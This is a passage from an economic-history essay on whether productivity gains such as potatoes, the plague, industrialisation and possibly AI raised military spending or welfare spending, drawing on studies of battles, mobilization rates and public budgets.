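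Iyigun and colleagues' main explanation is that potatoes made land less worth fighting over. People buy only a little more food when it gets cheaper, so a bigger harvest can be worth less in total. Suppose harvests grow by 10% and each 1% fall in price raises the amount people buy by 0.5%. The price then has to fall by about 17% for the whole harvest to sell, which leaves the harvest worth about 9% less than before. This lowers the value of the land and therefore the reward for conquering it.

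Another explanation is the opportunity cost of fighting, meaning what people give up in order to fight. In farming societies this was mostly farm work, and armies campaigned in the same warm months when farms needed workers. When a day's farming earns more, rebels are harder to recruit, and a ruler who sends men to war loses more taxable output.

Potatoes were also hard to seize because they could stay underground while an army passed. This may have made war less destructive for villagers and less profitable for looters. But soldiers could also dig them up, and a ready supply of potatoes may have helped prolong the fighting in the War of the Bavarian Succession (1778–79), nicknamed the Potato War. Cheap food of any kind makes an army less expensive to maintain, so it is unclear from theory alone whether a better crop brings more war or less.

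The study's data do not show which cause mattered. Nancy Qian, a co-author, told Kellogg Insight that she suspects land values but cannot say for sure. Potatoes made conflicts less likely to begin and had no clear effect on how long they lasted, which would fit either cheaper land or higher wages.

### Which wars became rarer

The battle count mixes wars between states with revolts, civil wars and feuds, which matters more for the question of military competition than anything else about the result. An earlier version under the same title (Iyigun, Nunn and Qian 2017) reported the two kinds separately. The estimate was −4.98 for civil conflict (standard error 1.93) and −3.03 for interstate conflict (standard error 3.04). The interstate estimate is compatible with a substantial fall, no change or a modest rise. Interstate battles were twice as common, yet the 2017 abstract attributed the result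 to civil conflict. The 2019 version no longer reports the two kinds separately.

The study also leaves out 1,491 colonial and naval battles. This is practical, since naval battles can't be matched to potato-growing land and colonial battles are poor evidence about the food supply of the countries that sent the troops. But it removes about a fifth of the battles before 1700 and nearly half of those after. If better-fed European states moved their wars overseas, the study would show fewer battles even if those states fought just as many.

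Iyigun and colleagues checked whether potatoes had displaced fighting to nearby areas. If they had, squares surrounded by good potato land should have seen more battles after 1700. The estimated effect of neighbouring land was instead negative (−3.14) and not significant, although including it also made the estimate for a square's own suitability too imprecise to be significant. The main result held in squares 800 km wide, which would contain much of any spillover. It also held (−8.03) when they excluded wars whose nearest opponents were more than 800 km apart. Potatoes therefore probably did not just push fighting into neighbouring areas. These checks still leave out colonial and naval battles.

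The single before-and-after estimate averages over uneven changes, and no half-century shows a significant effect by itself. Compared with 1401–1450, areas suited to potatoes saw relatively heavy fighting in 1551–1600 and 1651–1700, and these two periods account for a little under half of the measured fall. After 1700 the estimates are slightly negative, then strongly negative in 1801–1850, and then close to zero again. Some of the decline may be a return to normal after two unusually violent periods.

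Europe and its neighbours did not become peaceful either. Excluding colonial and naval battles, the catalogues list 468 battles in the seventeenth century, 556 in the eighteenth and 694 in the nineteenth. The period effects absorb this general increase, so the equation would not detect it if potatoes helped states across the region feed bigger armies and fight more often everywhere. There is reasonably good evidence that potatoes reduced local violence, especially civil conflict, in the places that could grow them, but it reveals little about whether they reduced war between states.

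### Sweet potatoes in China

Evidence from China also links a new crop to less rebellion. Jia (2014), in *Weather Shocks, Sweet Potatoes and Peasant Revolts in Historical China*, followed 267 prefectures over four centuries. Before sweet potatoes arrived, an exceptional drought raised the chance of a peasant revolt by about 0.7 percentage points, to more than twice the average. Sweet potatoes tolerate drought, and the link between drought and revolt weakened as the crop spread.

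They worked as insurance by making the worst years less desperate. Iyigun and colleagues looked for the same effect in Europe. Potatoes withstand cold, but their effect on fighting was no greater in very cold winters, so they seem to have mattered in ordinary years too. We can learn little about rivalry between states from either crop, least of all in China, where one government ruled the country for most of the period.

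### Who received the gain

The two European studies may differ because the income gains after the plague were easier to tax than the gains from the potato. After the plague, people spent much of their extra income on town-made goods, which were sold in markets where officials could tax them. Potatoes grew in gardens and on scraps of poor land, and they helped the poorest families most. A family that ate its own crop gained a great deal but left little for a ruler to collect, as Mayshar and colleagues' argument about grain and roots would predict. Cheaper land and higher wages cannot explain the difference, because the plague produced both on a larger scale than the potato did, and in Voigtländer and Voth's account war still increased.

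This explanation fits both results, but nobody has tested it directly, and one finding counts against it. In earlier work, Nunn and Qian found that potatoes increased population and the growth of cities. If towns are as easy to tax as Voigtländer and Voth argue, some of the potato gain must eventually have reached the treasury. It may have paid for the interstate and colonial wars that the potato study measures poorly or omits. The two studies would then be compatible, because a crop can make villagers less likely to revolt while giving their rulers more to spend on foreign wars.

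Most income from AI would pass through payrolls and company accounts, where a modern tax office can find it. In that respect, it is more like cloth and nails than potatoes. The exception is whatever people get free from AI and use at home.

### The two episodes on the three measures

The table's rough figures for the plague combine two assumptions from Voigtländer and Voth's model, a 52% tax on the surplus and 80% of revenue spent on war.

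| Per person, with subsistence at 100 | Around 1300 | Around 1700 |
|---|---|---|
| Income | 110 | 130 |
| Surplus | 10 | 30 |
| Tax revenue | 5.2 | 15.6 |
| Military spending | 4.2 | 12.5 |
| Military burden | 3.8% | 9.6% |

Military spending per person tripled, the military burden rose about two and a half times, and the military took about 42% of the gain in income per head. That figure is 52% of 80%, so it is only as reliable as those two rates. If the population also grew, the extra people consumed part of the added output, so the military's share of the total gain was smaller.

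None of the three measures is available for potatoes. Iyigun and colleagues counted battles but did not collect budget figures. Military spending rose steeply in Britain and several other states while the crop was spreading, but no one has worked out how much of that money came from potatoes. Jia's data on revolts also lack budget figures.

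## Why armies grew and then shrank as countries became richer

Industrialisation raised output far more than the plague or the potato had, and armies eventually grew with it. The average great power at war had 95,000 people under arms in the seventeenth century and 2.8 million in the twentieth. In recent decades armies have shrunk, although their countries are richer than ever. One main explanation is that railways made huge armies possible and long-range weapons later made them less useful. The other is that rising incomes first freed people from farming to become soldiers, and then made soldiers expensive compared with machines.

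### Mobilization since 1600

In *Technology and the Era of the Mass Army* (2012), Onorato, Scheve and Stasavage collected data on the size of the armed forces of thirteen great powers between 1600 and 2000. They excluded reserves, colonial troops and police, and divided the totals by population to get each power's mobilization rate. The averages below cover only years when a power was at war.

| Century | Average size of forces | Average mobilization rate | Share of years at war |
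|---|---|---|---|
| 17th | 95,000 | 1.8% | 65% |
| 18th | 180,000 | 1.6% | 60% |
| 19th | 482,000 | 1.7% | 25% |
| 20th | 2,763,000 | 3.4% | 23% |

For three centuries, wartime forces grew only about as fast as the population. The mobilization rate then doubled in the twentieth century, mainly because of the two world wars. Nineteen of the twenty highest rates on record come from that century. The exception is the highest, Sweden's 19% in 1632, but foreigners made up more than four-fifths of the troops under Swedish command in several key battles of that war.

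The early figures are rough. The *Online Appendix for Technology and the Era of the Mass Army* explains that some are officially reported army sizes, which governments had reason to exaggerate. The Ottoman figures include the same estimate of 70,000 provincial cavalry for every year covered. If the early armies were smaller than their governments reported, the later growth was greater than the table suggests.

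### Railways and missiles

Before railways, food supply limited the size of armies. Soldiers could walk to a battlefield, but horses and wagons had to carry their supplies, so most armies ate what they found along the way. Napoleon's armies moved quickly partly because they would have starved if they had stayed in one place. Trains could supply millions of men, and the telegraph let generals command them. France made the first major military use of railways in its 1859 campaign in Italy.

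Onorato and colleagues argue that later advances in the same technologies made armies smaller. With radar, lasers, satellites and guided missiles, a state can destroy a target without sending an army to it, and a large concentration of troops becomes a target itself. From the late 1970s, Soviet planners feared that American precision weapons would defeat their plan to push a mass army west across Europe.

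To test this argument, the researchers looked for lasting changes at three dates, using 443 observations, each covering one great power in one year of war. They compared each country with itself over time, which removes the effect of fixed differences between countries, such as geography.

| Date | Event | Change in size of forces | Change in mobilization rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1789 | French Revolution | −24,000 (not significant) | +0.3 points (not significant) |
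| 1859 | Military use of railways | +2.0 million | +2.1 points |
| 1970 | Modern cruise missiles | −1.2 million | −2.0 points |

The result for 1789 contradicts a common view that the French Revolution created the mass army by turning subjects into citizens who would fight for their nation. France's army reached 732,000 men in 1794, double its previous peak of 364,000 in 1747. But that was only 2.7% of the population, and the share fell to 1.4% by 1797. France mobilized more than 15% in the First World War. Nationalism may still have mattered later. Onorato and colleagues used literacy as a proxy for nationalism, since schools taught national loyalty, and found that higher literacy was associated with larger armies only in countries with extensive railways.

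A change at a particular date could have many causes, so the researchers also measured the technologies directly. Each extra thousand kilometres of railway track was associated with about 44,000 more people in the wartime forces. When the researchers controlled for track length, the 1859 jump in the size of these forces fell from 2.0 million to 0.2 million and was no longer statistically significant. The jump in the mobilization rate fell only from 2.1 to 1.2 percentage points and remained significant, so track length accounts for less than half of it.

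States that wanted large armies might have built more railways, which would exaggerate the effect of railways on army size. Against this, Onorato and colleagues cite the economist Dan Bogart, who found that governments facing military threats tended to nationalise their railways but then built less new track. They also compared the British army with the British navy, which had little use for trains. Between 1813 and 1917 the navy grew by a little over 150% and the army by 1,231%. The link between track and army size also appeared in a sample of 60 countries. The evidence that railways made armies larger is therefore fairly strong, though the trench warfare of 1914–18 also needed more soldiers than sailors for reasons unrelated to transport.

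The evidence for missiles is weaker. Powers with cruise missiles mobilized 1.3 percentage points less of their population, or about 3 points less after the researchers controlled for income, democracy and other factors. The link disappears when both world wars are excluded. Great powers have fought few wars since 1970, and replacing cruise missiles with nuclear weapons in the equation gives similar results, so researchers cannot tell from the data which weapon mattered. The journal version, *Technology and the Era of the Mass Army* (2014), reaches the same conclusions about railways, long-range weapons and the French Revolution.

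### What the world wars took

The two world wars show how much an industrial society can give to its armed forces. The table shows peak government spending for each of the main powers in the First World War (Broadberry and Harrison 2005, *The Economics of World War I*) and peak military spending in the Second (Broadberry and Harrison 2008, *Economics of the World Wars*).

| Country | First World War: all government spending, share of GDP | Second World War: military spending, share of national income |
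|---|---|---|
| Britain | 64% (1916) | 55% (1943) |
| France | 54% (1918) | – |
| Germany | 59% (1917) | 70% (1943) |
| United States | 17% (1918) | 42% (1943–44) |
| Soviet Union | – | 61% (1942–43) |
| Japan | – | 76% (1944) |
| Italy | – | 23% (1941) |

The First World War column includes civilian spending, but that spending was small. In 1913 the entire government budget was about 10% of GDP in France and Germany, 8% in Britain and 2% in the United States.

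The countries that fought the First World War mobilized 70 million of their 1.1 billion people, or 6.4%. In the Second World War, the figures were 110 million out of 1.7 billion, or 6.5%. These totals include poor colonies that sent few soldiers, so the rates for the main powers were much higher. The highest wartime rate for any great power in the twentieth century was 16%. The United States had 2.9 million people in uniform in 1918, according to *Until it's Over, Over There* (2004), which was about 3% of its population. By the last year of the Second World War it had 12 million, according to Higgs in *Wartime Prosperity*, or about 18% of its armed forces and civilian labour force combined.

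Richer countries mobilized more of their people as well as more of their income. Broadberry and Harrison compared 19 countries and colonial territories in the First World War, allowing for how long each fought and how far it was from the front. Each extra $1,000 of income per head (in 1990 prices) raised the share of men aged 15 to 49 who served by nearly 8 percentage points. Richer countries also gave each soldier more weapons.

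Poor countries had trouble mobilizing because so many of their people were peasants. In the First World War, Russia's cities went hungry while the countryside still had food, and the Russian Empire collapsed in 1917. Before the war, many observers had expected Russia to have an advantage in a long war because it could feed itself, while Britain would starve. But the Russian army took men and horses from the farms, and factories switched from cloth and tools to weapons. Peasants could no longer buy much with the money they earned from selling grain, so they sold less and ate more of it themselves. The government kept the official price of food low, which gave them even less reason to sell. Britain did not starve, and its farmers received higher prices and grew more.

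Surplus domestic product is meant to capture this same difference between total output and surplus. In 1913 Britain's colonies, excluding self-governing dominions such as Canada, had eight times Britain's population and about the same output, but their people needed most of that output to live. Broadberry and Harrison note one major exception to the pattern, the Soviet Union, which was still poor in 1942 yet devoted about 60% of its income to the war without collapsing. They attribute this to Stalin's collective farms, which let the state take food whether or not peasants wanted to sell it.

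Broadberry and Harrison doubt that states will ever again devote as large a share of output to war as they did in the two world wars. They argue that before 1914, too many people had to work on the land and governments were too inefficient to mobilize the rest. After 1945, any rich or large country could build devastating nuclear weapons for a few billion dollars. The first point fits the idea that a state's surplus limits what it can spend on war. The second suggests that military spending need not grow in step with the surplus if a cheap weapon is enough to deter an attack.

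### Farmers, soldiers and machines

*The rise and fall of armies* (Adams, 2024) uses rising income alone to explain why armies grew and then shrank. In its model, two countries are always at war. People in each country are either soldiers or workers, and workers produce food, military equipment or consumer goods. Everyone needs a fixed amount of food.

When productivity is low, nearly everyone has to farm. In one of Adams's examples, food takes 90% of output, which leaves little for soldiers or weapons. As productivity rises, the country needs fewer farmers to feed it, and the state can make soldiers of some who no longer need to farm. The mobilization rate and the military burden both rise.

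Further growth makes soldiers more expensive, because a worker who becomes a soldier stops producing, and the country loses more output when its workers are more productive. If productivity doubles, each recruit could have made twice as many rifles or trucks as before, so the army buys more equipment and recruits fewer people.

How far this goes depends on the elasticity of substitution (ε), which measures how easily equipment can replace soldiers. In the model,

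equipment per soldier is proportional to (productivity)^ε

If ε is exactly 1, doubling productivity doubles the equipment per soldier, and the ratio of soldiers' share of the population to equipment's share of income does not change. If ε is above 1, equipment per soldier grows faster than productivity, and soldiers' share of the population eventually falls. Adams estimates ε at 1.15 to 1.24. At 1.24, doubling productivity gives each soldier about 2.4 times as much equipment.

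Adams tested the model on up to 146 countries between 1816 and 2007. The mobilization rate first rose with income and then fell. It peaked at an estimated income of roughly $5,000 per head in 1990 prices, about what Britain and the United States had in 1913. Since 1950, a country with twice the income has had a mobilization rate about 8% lower, or 18% lower in years of war.

To estimate ε, Adams divided each country's military burden by its mobilization rate and measured how this ratio changed with income. In Adams's results table, the ratio rose by 0.11% for each 1% rise in income (the text gives 0.14%), and by 0.18% in war years. Armies seem to have replaced people with equipment. But the ratio would also rise if a state replaced conscripts on token wages with professionals paid market rates, without buying more weapons. The true elasticity may therefore be lower than the estimate.

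### What two equal rivals spend

The model also predicts how much of a very rich country's income would go to arms. This depends on the contestable share, θ, which is the part of the two rivals' combined surplus that military power can win or lose. Adams applies it to the consumer goods left after both countries have paid for food and weapons. Each country keeps the rest of its own goods safely, and the two divide the contested part in proportion to their military power:

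consumption = (1 − θ) × own goods + θ × own share of military power × both countries' goods

A country that spends more on arms wins a larger share of the contested goods, but it has fewer goods of its own and makes the total smaller. Each country chooses the spending that leaves it with the most consumption, given what its rival spends. When productivity is very high, food takes almost none of its income and soldiers are almost none of its population. Two equal rivals then divide their income as follows:

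arms = θ/2  
consumption = 1 − θ/2

Suppose each country has an income of 100. If θ is 0.05, each spends 2.5 on arms and consumes 97.5. If one country disarmed alone, it would lose all the contested goods and consume only 95. If it instead doubled its arms spending to 5, it would win two-thirds of the contested goods but consume only 96.7. So neither country has a reason to change its spending, although both could consume 100 if they could agree to disarm.

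If θ is 1, military power determines how all consumer goods are divided, and each country spends 50 on arms. If one country cut its spending to 40 while its rival stayed at 50, it would get four-ninths of the 110 consumer goods available, or 48.9. If it instead raised its spending to 60, it would get 49.1. Both amounts are slightly less than the 50 it gets by matching its rival.

Productivity does not appear in the result, so once countries are rich enough, further growth does not change the burden. If both countries' incomes rise from 100 to 1,000 and θ stays at 0.05, each country's arms spending rises from 2.5 to 25. The burden remains 2.5%, and each country spends 2.5% of its added income on arms. Anything that let a stronger army seize or control more of a rival's output, as AI might, would raise the burden even if incomes stayed the same.

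The equations also imply that, at very high incomes, growth in one country raises military spending equally in both, because each spends θ/4 of their combined income. Suppose θ is 0.05 and one country's income doubles from 100 to 200 while the other's stays at 100. Both raise their spending from 2.5 to 3.75. The growing country's burden falls from 2.5% to 1.9% of its income, while its rival's rises to 3.75%. The growing country spends only 1.25% of its extra income on arms, but its rival has to spend the same additional amount with no extra income.

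As predicted, countries at war spend a smaller share of their income on arms when they are richer than their opponents, but the effect is smaller than the calculation above implies. Adams estimates that doubling a country's income relative to its opponents' lowers that share by 7–9%, rather than 25%.

### How far the model applies to very high productivity

In the long run, the model predicts an army with almost no soldiers and a military burden that settles above zero. At the elasticities Adams estimated, the mobilization rate would fall very slowly as productivity rises. If equipment's share of income stays constant, a tenfold rise in productivity reduces the rate by 29% with an elasticity of 1.15 and by 42% with one of 1.24. Even at the higher elasticity, a 90% reduction would require productivity to rise nearly 15,000-fold. These estimates come from a period when most weapons needed a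 crew, so weapons that operate themselves could make the decline much faster.

The model also assumes that everyone who leaves the army can do productive work. Soldiers become expensive because the civilian work they could do instead becomes more valuable. If AI raised output while leaving many people without jobs, the country would lose little by making them soldiers. It might still prefer machines because they fought better, but no longer because civilian work was so valuable.

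The prediction that the burden settles at a steady level has weak support. Across all years, the burden rises with income once a country passes about $1,000 per head, with no sign of levelling off. In war years, it rises until income reaches roughly $8,000 and then falls. Adams acknowledges that the evidence on this trend is mixed. Adams also does not measure θ directly, so the formula can show how the burden would respond to a change in θ but cannot predict the level of the burden.

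The basic model also assumes war in every period. It leaves out bargaining, which often prevents wars, and governments that care about something other than their citizens' consumption. In an extension, Adams lets the two countries meet repeatedly and threaten to punish each other for arming. They may then choose to disarm, because a country that cheats would gain now but lose later, and faster growth makes the later loss larger. Suppose θ is 1 and each country values a unit of consumption in the next period half as much as a unit today. Without growth, no threat is strong enough to keep them disarmed, but disarmament can last if both grow by 20% per period.

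This is a reason to think that rapid growth could reduce military spending, but only if both countries expect the growth and quickly notice if the other cheats. In the same model, they could also keep arming, so it shows only that restraint is possible.

### Comparing the two explanations

Adams agrees with Onorato and colleagues that machines have replaced soldiers in rich countries. They disagree more about the earlier growth. Adams shows the mobilization rate rising over nine centuries, while Onorato and colleagues' averages are flat from 1600 to 1900 and then jump. Hired foreigners raise the seventeenth-century average for Sweden and the Netherlands, which may hide some of the gradual growth. But if income alone explained the growth, we would expect a clearer rise in the nineteenth century, when western Europe was industrialising.

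Neither study fully tests the other's explanation. Onorato and colleagues controlled for income and found no clear effect on mobilization, but they tested for a straight-line relationship, which could miss an effect that rises and then falls. Adams did not control for railways. Both explanations could be true, because a country that wants a large army needs workers it can spare from farming and trains to supply them once they are soldiers. I think army size most likely depended on both income, which determined how many soldiers a country could afford, and railways, which determined how many it could use.

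Military spending and troop numbers have also moved separately since the cold war. According to *Bringing the Military Back In*, the world's armed forces shrank from 28.3 million to about 22.3 million people in the 1990s. Spending fell too, but began to rise again at the end of the decade. A smaller army is therefore poor evidence that a country is spending less on military competition.

### The industrial and wartime episodes on the three measures

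The rows for 1870–1913 are based on Castillo and colleagues' findings about the military burden. The wartime rows use Broadberry and Harrison's figures, with output before each war set at 100. They are approximate because they combine spending shares in current prices with output in constant prices.

| Episode | Amount spent | Burden | Share of the gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| France, Germany and United States, 1870–1913 | Rose roughly in line with output | Roughly steady, at most about 10% by 1913 | About the same as the burden |
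| Japan, 1870–1913 | Rose much faster than output | More than doubled | More than twice the original burden |
| Britain, 1913–16 (all government spending) | 8 to 69 | 8% to 64% | More than the whole gain of 8 |
| Germany, 1913–17 (all government spending) | 10 to 48 | 10% to 59% | None to divide, as output fell by 18% |
| United States, 1939–44 | 1 to 84 | 1% to 42% | About 83% |

The American row assumes that output exactly doubled, as Broadberry and Harrison say it did during the war. Although more than four-fifths of the gain went to the military, Americans had slightly more left for everything else than before, 116 compared with 99. Britain's output grew by only 8% in the First World War, so nearly all the extra government spending had to come from existing consumption and investment, or from imports and the sale of foreign assets.

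## How public budgets moved from arms to welfare

Military spending made up 89% of the British budget in 1780, during a war, and about 4% of public spending in the average rich country in the mid-1990s. Cuts in military spending paid for only a small part of the welfare state. Output grew greatly, governments took a much larger share of it, and they spent nearly all of the increase on civilian programmes.

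### Before 1914, most of the gain stayed outside the budget

The first industrial countries had small governments. Eloranta calculates in *Warfare and Welfare* that between 1870 and 1913 military spending averaged 3.7% of GDP in France, 2.6% in Britain and Germany, and 0.7% in the United States. The British military took 37.5% of central government spending, so the central budget was about 7% of GDP. Social programmes took even less than the military. Households and firms therefore kept most of what industrialisation added, and arms took a few per cent of it.

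Eloranta's figure of 8.9% for the military's share of the French budget in the same period must be a mistake. Military spending was 3.7% of GDP, so an 8.9% share would imply a central budget of about 42% of GDP, four times its actual size in 1913.

The military's share of public budgets began to fall while its share of the economy was rising. After the First World War, the military's share of the British budget halved to 18%, although its share of GDP rose slightly. The central budget must therefore have at least doubled relative to GDP, to more than 14%. War debts and new social programmes accounted for much of the increase. In France, military spending averaged 7.2% of GDP between 1920 and 1938, nearly twice its pre-war level.

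The economic historian Peter Lindert collected the longest series on social transfers, which cover pensions, health care, welfare and unemployment benefits but not education. In *Beyond Guns and Butter*, Eloranta and Kauppila reproduce his figures for five countries.

| Social transfers, % of GDP | 1880 | 1910 | 1930 | 1960 | 1990 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 7.3 | 11.7 |
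| Britain | 0.9 | 1.4 | 2.2 | 10.2 | 18.1 |
| Finland | 0.7 | 0.9 | 3.0 | 8.8 | 24.7 |
| Sweden | 0.7 | 1.0 | 2.6 | 10.8 | 32.2 |
| Belgium | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 13.1 | 23.1 |

In 1910 Britain spent more on its armed forces than on social transfers. By 1990 no country in the table came close to doing so. Social spending kept growing after conservative governments came to power around 1980. Lindert found that only three of the 21 leading industrial democracies had since cut the share of GDP they spent on public health care, and only two had cut the share spent on public pensions.

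### How governments divided growth after 1960

Eloranta and Kauppila also quote averages for rich countries from the economists Vito Tanzi and Ludger Schuknecht. Public spending rose from about 28% of GDP in 1960 to 46% in 1996, while defence spending fell from 3.4% in 1960 to 2.0% in 1995. Civilian spending therefore rose from about 24.6% of GDP to 44%, an increase of 19.4 points. The 1.4 points saved on defence could have covered at most about 7% of that increase.

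The military burden fell to 2% of GDP between 1960 and 1995, so by the averaging rule the military took less than 2% of growth over that period. Total public spending rose as a share of GDP, so governments must have spent more than 46% of growth. Less than one-twentieth of this added spending went to arms, whereas rulers in early modern Europe had spent roughly four-fifths of their added revenue on war.

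The same reasoning applies to Lindert's figures. Between 1960 and 1990, social transfers took more than 32% of Sweden's growth, more than 18% of Britain's and more than 11% of America's.

The United States had an unusually high military burden at the start of this period. It spent about 9% of GDP on its forces in 1960 and about 3.4% in 2024, while its real output grew roughly six and a half times. With output in 1960 set at 100, the calculation is

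military spending in 1960 = 9% × 100 = 9  
military spending in 2024 = 3.4% × 650 = 22  
share of the gain = (22 − 9) ÷ (650 − 100) = 2.4%

The United States more than doubled its real military spending, but 97.6% of its growth went to other things. That figure is calculated from rounded inputs, but plausible errors in them would change it by only a few tenths of a percentage point.

For the world as a whole, Our World in Data's *Long-run trends in military spending and personnel* (2018) reports that real military spending has tripled in recent decades. If world output grew about sevenfold over the same period, then

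share of the gain = (3 − 1) ÷ (7 − 1) × original burden = one-third of the original burden

So the military's share of each new dollar was a third of its earlier share. Population growth explains most of the rise in total military spending. Military spending per person has stayed roughly level since 1960, so almost none of the growth in income per person went to arms.

Military spending can be a small share of the economy and still cost a great deal. Coe and Dalton estimate that arming between 1960 and 2008 cost at least three times as much as war.

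### Why burdens fell while surplus and arms moved closer together

Barnum and colleagues found that the correlation between surplus and military spending reached a two-century high. That is consistent with these falling burdens, because a correlation measures how well one quantity predicts another, not how large a share one is of the other.

Suppose three countries have surpluses of 100, 200 and 400, and spend 12, 8 and 20 on arms. The correlation between surplus and arms spending is 0.79, because the smallest country spends a larger share of its surplus than the others. Later their surpluses grow tenfold, to 1,000, 2,000 and 4,000, and they spend 20, 40 and 80 on arms. All three now spend more than before, but their shares have fallen from 12%, 4% and 5% to 2% each. The correlation has still risen to 1, because arms spending is now proportional to surplus.

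Something like this appears to have happened to real states. A country's surplus now better predicts how its military budget compares with other countries', while the typical military burden has fallen. One possible reason for the closer correlation is that most governments can now tax, so fewer rich countries have weak militaries for lack of revenue. If AI enlarges a country's surplus, this correlation is a reason to expect a bigger military budget, but not to expect the military to take a bigger share.

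### Votes, ageing and income

In Eloranta and Kauppila's summary, Lindert argues that democratic institutions mattered most to the growth of social spending until the Second World War, and that the ageing of the population and the success of existing programmes were decisive after it. Democracy mattered because it gave poorer people the vote, and they gained more from pensions and unemployment pay than the propertied voters who had chosen nineteenth-century parliaments. Once a pension scheme existed, a growing number of old people depended on it and voted to keep it.

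If this is right, democracy should also have restrained military spending. Eloranta compared 16 countries in several years, using a democracy scale from 0 to 10. In 1920, the fitted line gave a military burden of 8.6% for a complete autocracy and 1.6% for a full democracy, and differences in democracy accounted for 46% of the variation between countries. But in 1900 and 1910, the more democratic countries spent slightly more on arms, and differences in democracy accounted for less than 4% of the variation.

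Rota (2011), in *Military Burden and the Democracy Puzzle*, found the same reversal in a larger group of countries. More democratic countries had higher military burdens before 1914 but lower ones after 1920. Rota's explanation is that late nineteenth-century states built efficient tax offices before they gave most people the vote. Their governments could raise a lot of money and answered to few people for how they spent it, so they paid for colonies and fortified borders. Mass voting after the First World War brought demands for social spending, which limited what governments could spend on arms.

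This account separates two effects of political development that are usually conflated. Better tax collection makes more money available for arms, while a wider vote gives more people a say in whether to spend it that way. The evidence for the second effect is uncertain because the interwar dictatorships included Germany, Italy and Japan, which were arming for conquest. The dictatorships' military burdens may reflect those three countries' aims more than a general difference between dictatorships and democracies.

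Another explanation, Wagner's law, needs no change in politics. It holds that people want proportionally more government as they grow richer. If public spending rises by 1.3% for every 1% rise in income, doubling income multiplies public spending by about 2.5 and raises its share of output by nearly a quarter. Eloranta's comparisons give this some support. In 1930 each extra $1,000 of income per head was associated with a military burden about 0.6 points lower and social spending about 0.5 points higher. But income accounted for only about a quarter of the variation in either. In 1938, when several countries were preparing for war, it accounted for just 1% of the variation in military burdens.

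Income also cannot explain why some rich countries spend more on welfare than others. The United States was richer than Sweden in 1990 but spent about a third as large a share of its GDP on social transfers. Rising income probably made large welfare states affordable, and political choices then determined how much each country spent on them.

### War as a cause of welfare

War may have enlarged the welfare state. The economists Alan Peacock and Jack Wiseman argued in 1961 that a major war makes taxpayers willing to tolerate higher taxes. This is the ratchet in Tilly's cycle, except that the new revenue eventually pays for pensions and hospitals. Karen Rasler and William Thompson later found the effect mainly after global wars, such as the Napoleonic Wars and the two world wars.

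Newer data support the part of the argument about taxes. The Kiel Institute's *Rearming for deterrence and war* (2025) summarises the budgets of 20 countries over 150 years. More than a decade after a military build-up began, tax revenues were still 20–30% above their original level, and top tax rates were about 15 percentage points higher. Governments rarely repealed a new tax completely. Other factors also raised taxes over this period, so war does not explain the entire increase.

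The British social-policy scholar Richard Titmuss thought that war encouraged social welfare because governments needed people as well as money, and so had to look after the health and morale of millions of soldiers and munitions workers. During the Boer War, army doctors turned away many unfit volunteers, and the resulting alarm helped bring about school meals and medical inspections for children. In the Second World War, bombing endangered rich and poor alike, so the British government set up emergency services for everyone.

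In their 2016 book *Taxing the Rich*, Kenneth Scheve and David Stasavage, who also co-wrote the study of mass armies, argue that conscription strengthened the case for taxing the rich. When a government conscripts poor men to fight while business owners profit from war orders, people can argue that it is only fair for the rich to pay higher taxes in return. Countries that raised mass armies in the First World War increased their top tax rates much more than countries that did not. According to the book, this argument loses its force when wars no longer require mass armies. Autonomous weapons would weaken it further, since governments would need few soldiers and there would be less sacrifice to compensate.

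Herbert Obinger and colleagues widened the question by separating preparation for war, the fighting and its aftermath, since each can push social policy in a different direction. A government that wants healthy recruits may expand health care before a war, then cut civilian spending to pay for the fighting. Afterwards it has to support widows, orphans and disabled veterans, and those programmes may later grow to cover other people.

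Sweden is the hardest case to explain with any of these theories. It fought in neither world war, yet by 1990 it had the largest welfare state of Lindert's five countries, while the United States, which fought in both, had the smallest. Sweden's social transfers were already slightly larger than Britain's in 1930. The two countries were almost level in 1960, and most of the later gap between them opened after that, more than 15 years after the Second World War ended.

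War affected Sweden even though it was neutral. The Kiel Institute notes that Sweden and Switzerland rearmed during the world wars and taxed their citizens to pay for it, and Sweden kept its military spending high during the cold war. The Swedish case shows that a country can build a large welfare state without fighting a war, but preparing for a mass war may still have helped.

Finland fought in the Second World War, but its welfare state still grew slowly. Parliament passed a national pension law in 1937, before the war. The government introduced a general child allowance in 1948, but the main expansion began with the disability-pension and health-insurance laws of the 1960s, during rapid economic growth. Left-wing parties had become stronger after the war, and Finnish governments copied Sweden closely. The simplest reading is that the war made higher taxes and a larger state acceptable,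 while voters and economic growth determined what the state did later.

Lindert's table does not show how much the war contributed, because it has no figures between 1930 and 1960. Those years include the Great Depression as well as the Second World War, and both gave governments reasons to expand social programmes.

### Do arms displace welfare?

A government can pay for more weapons by cutting civilian programmes, raising taxes or borrowing. In *How governments finance and defund military spending*, Bolouri, Lohse and Qari (2026) estimated how 167 countries combined these options. The table shows the average amount from each source per extra $100 of military spending. For high-debt countries, the borrowing figure is $100 minus the other two amounts.

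| Source of the money | All countries | Low-debt countries | High-debt countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Borrowing | $62 | $75 | $41 |
| Higher taxes | $20 | $11 | $33 |
| Cuts to civilian spending | $18 | $14 | $26 |

Each extra dollar spent on arms takes much less than a dollar from civilian programmes. They lose more when the military build-up is large or the government is already deep in debt. An AI boom that improved public finances would therefore make it easier to buy weapons without cutting welfare.

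In *Guns and Butter*, Marzian and Trebesch (2026) studied 114 military build-ups in 20 countries between 1870 and 2022 and found little evidence that governments cut social spending when they armed. Governments borrowed and raised taxes, and taxes stayed high for at least 15 years while the debt came down. In that case, taxpayers have less to spend on themselves, while welfare recipients lose little.

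Politicians have good reason not to cut spending openly. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Beware the Costs of the Global Rearmament Boom* cites a British poll from June 2025 in which 49% wanted more defence spending, but 57% opposed higher taxes to pay for it and 53% opposed cuts to other programmes. A government can postpone both the tax rises and the cuts by borrowing.

The International Monetary Fund (IMF) found more displacement in *Defense Spending* (2026), which covers up to 164 economies since 1946. According to Scroll.in, borrowing paid for about two-thirds of the military build-ups, and public debt rose by about 7 percentage points of GDP within three years. When governments cut other programmes instead of borrowing, spending on health, education and social protection fell sharply. In wartime, debt rose by 14 points, and governments cut social spending however they financed the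 war. According to an IMF (2026) presentation of the research, shifting money between programmes played a major role in a quarter of the build-ups.

These results conflict less than they first appear to. If only a quarter of governments make large cuts, the average cut will be small, even though people in those countries lose a great deal. The IMF also covered many more countries than Marzian and Trebesch did, presumably including more poor ones that struggle to borrow. But the two studies do seem to disagree about wartime.

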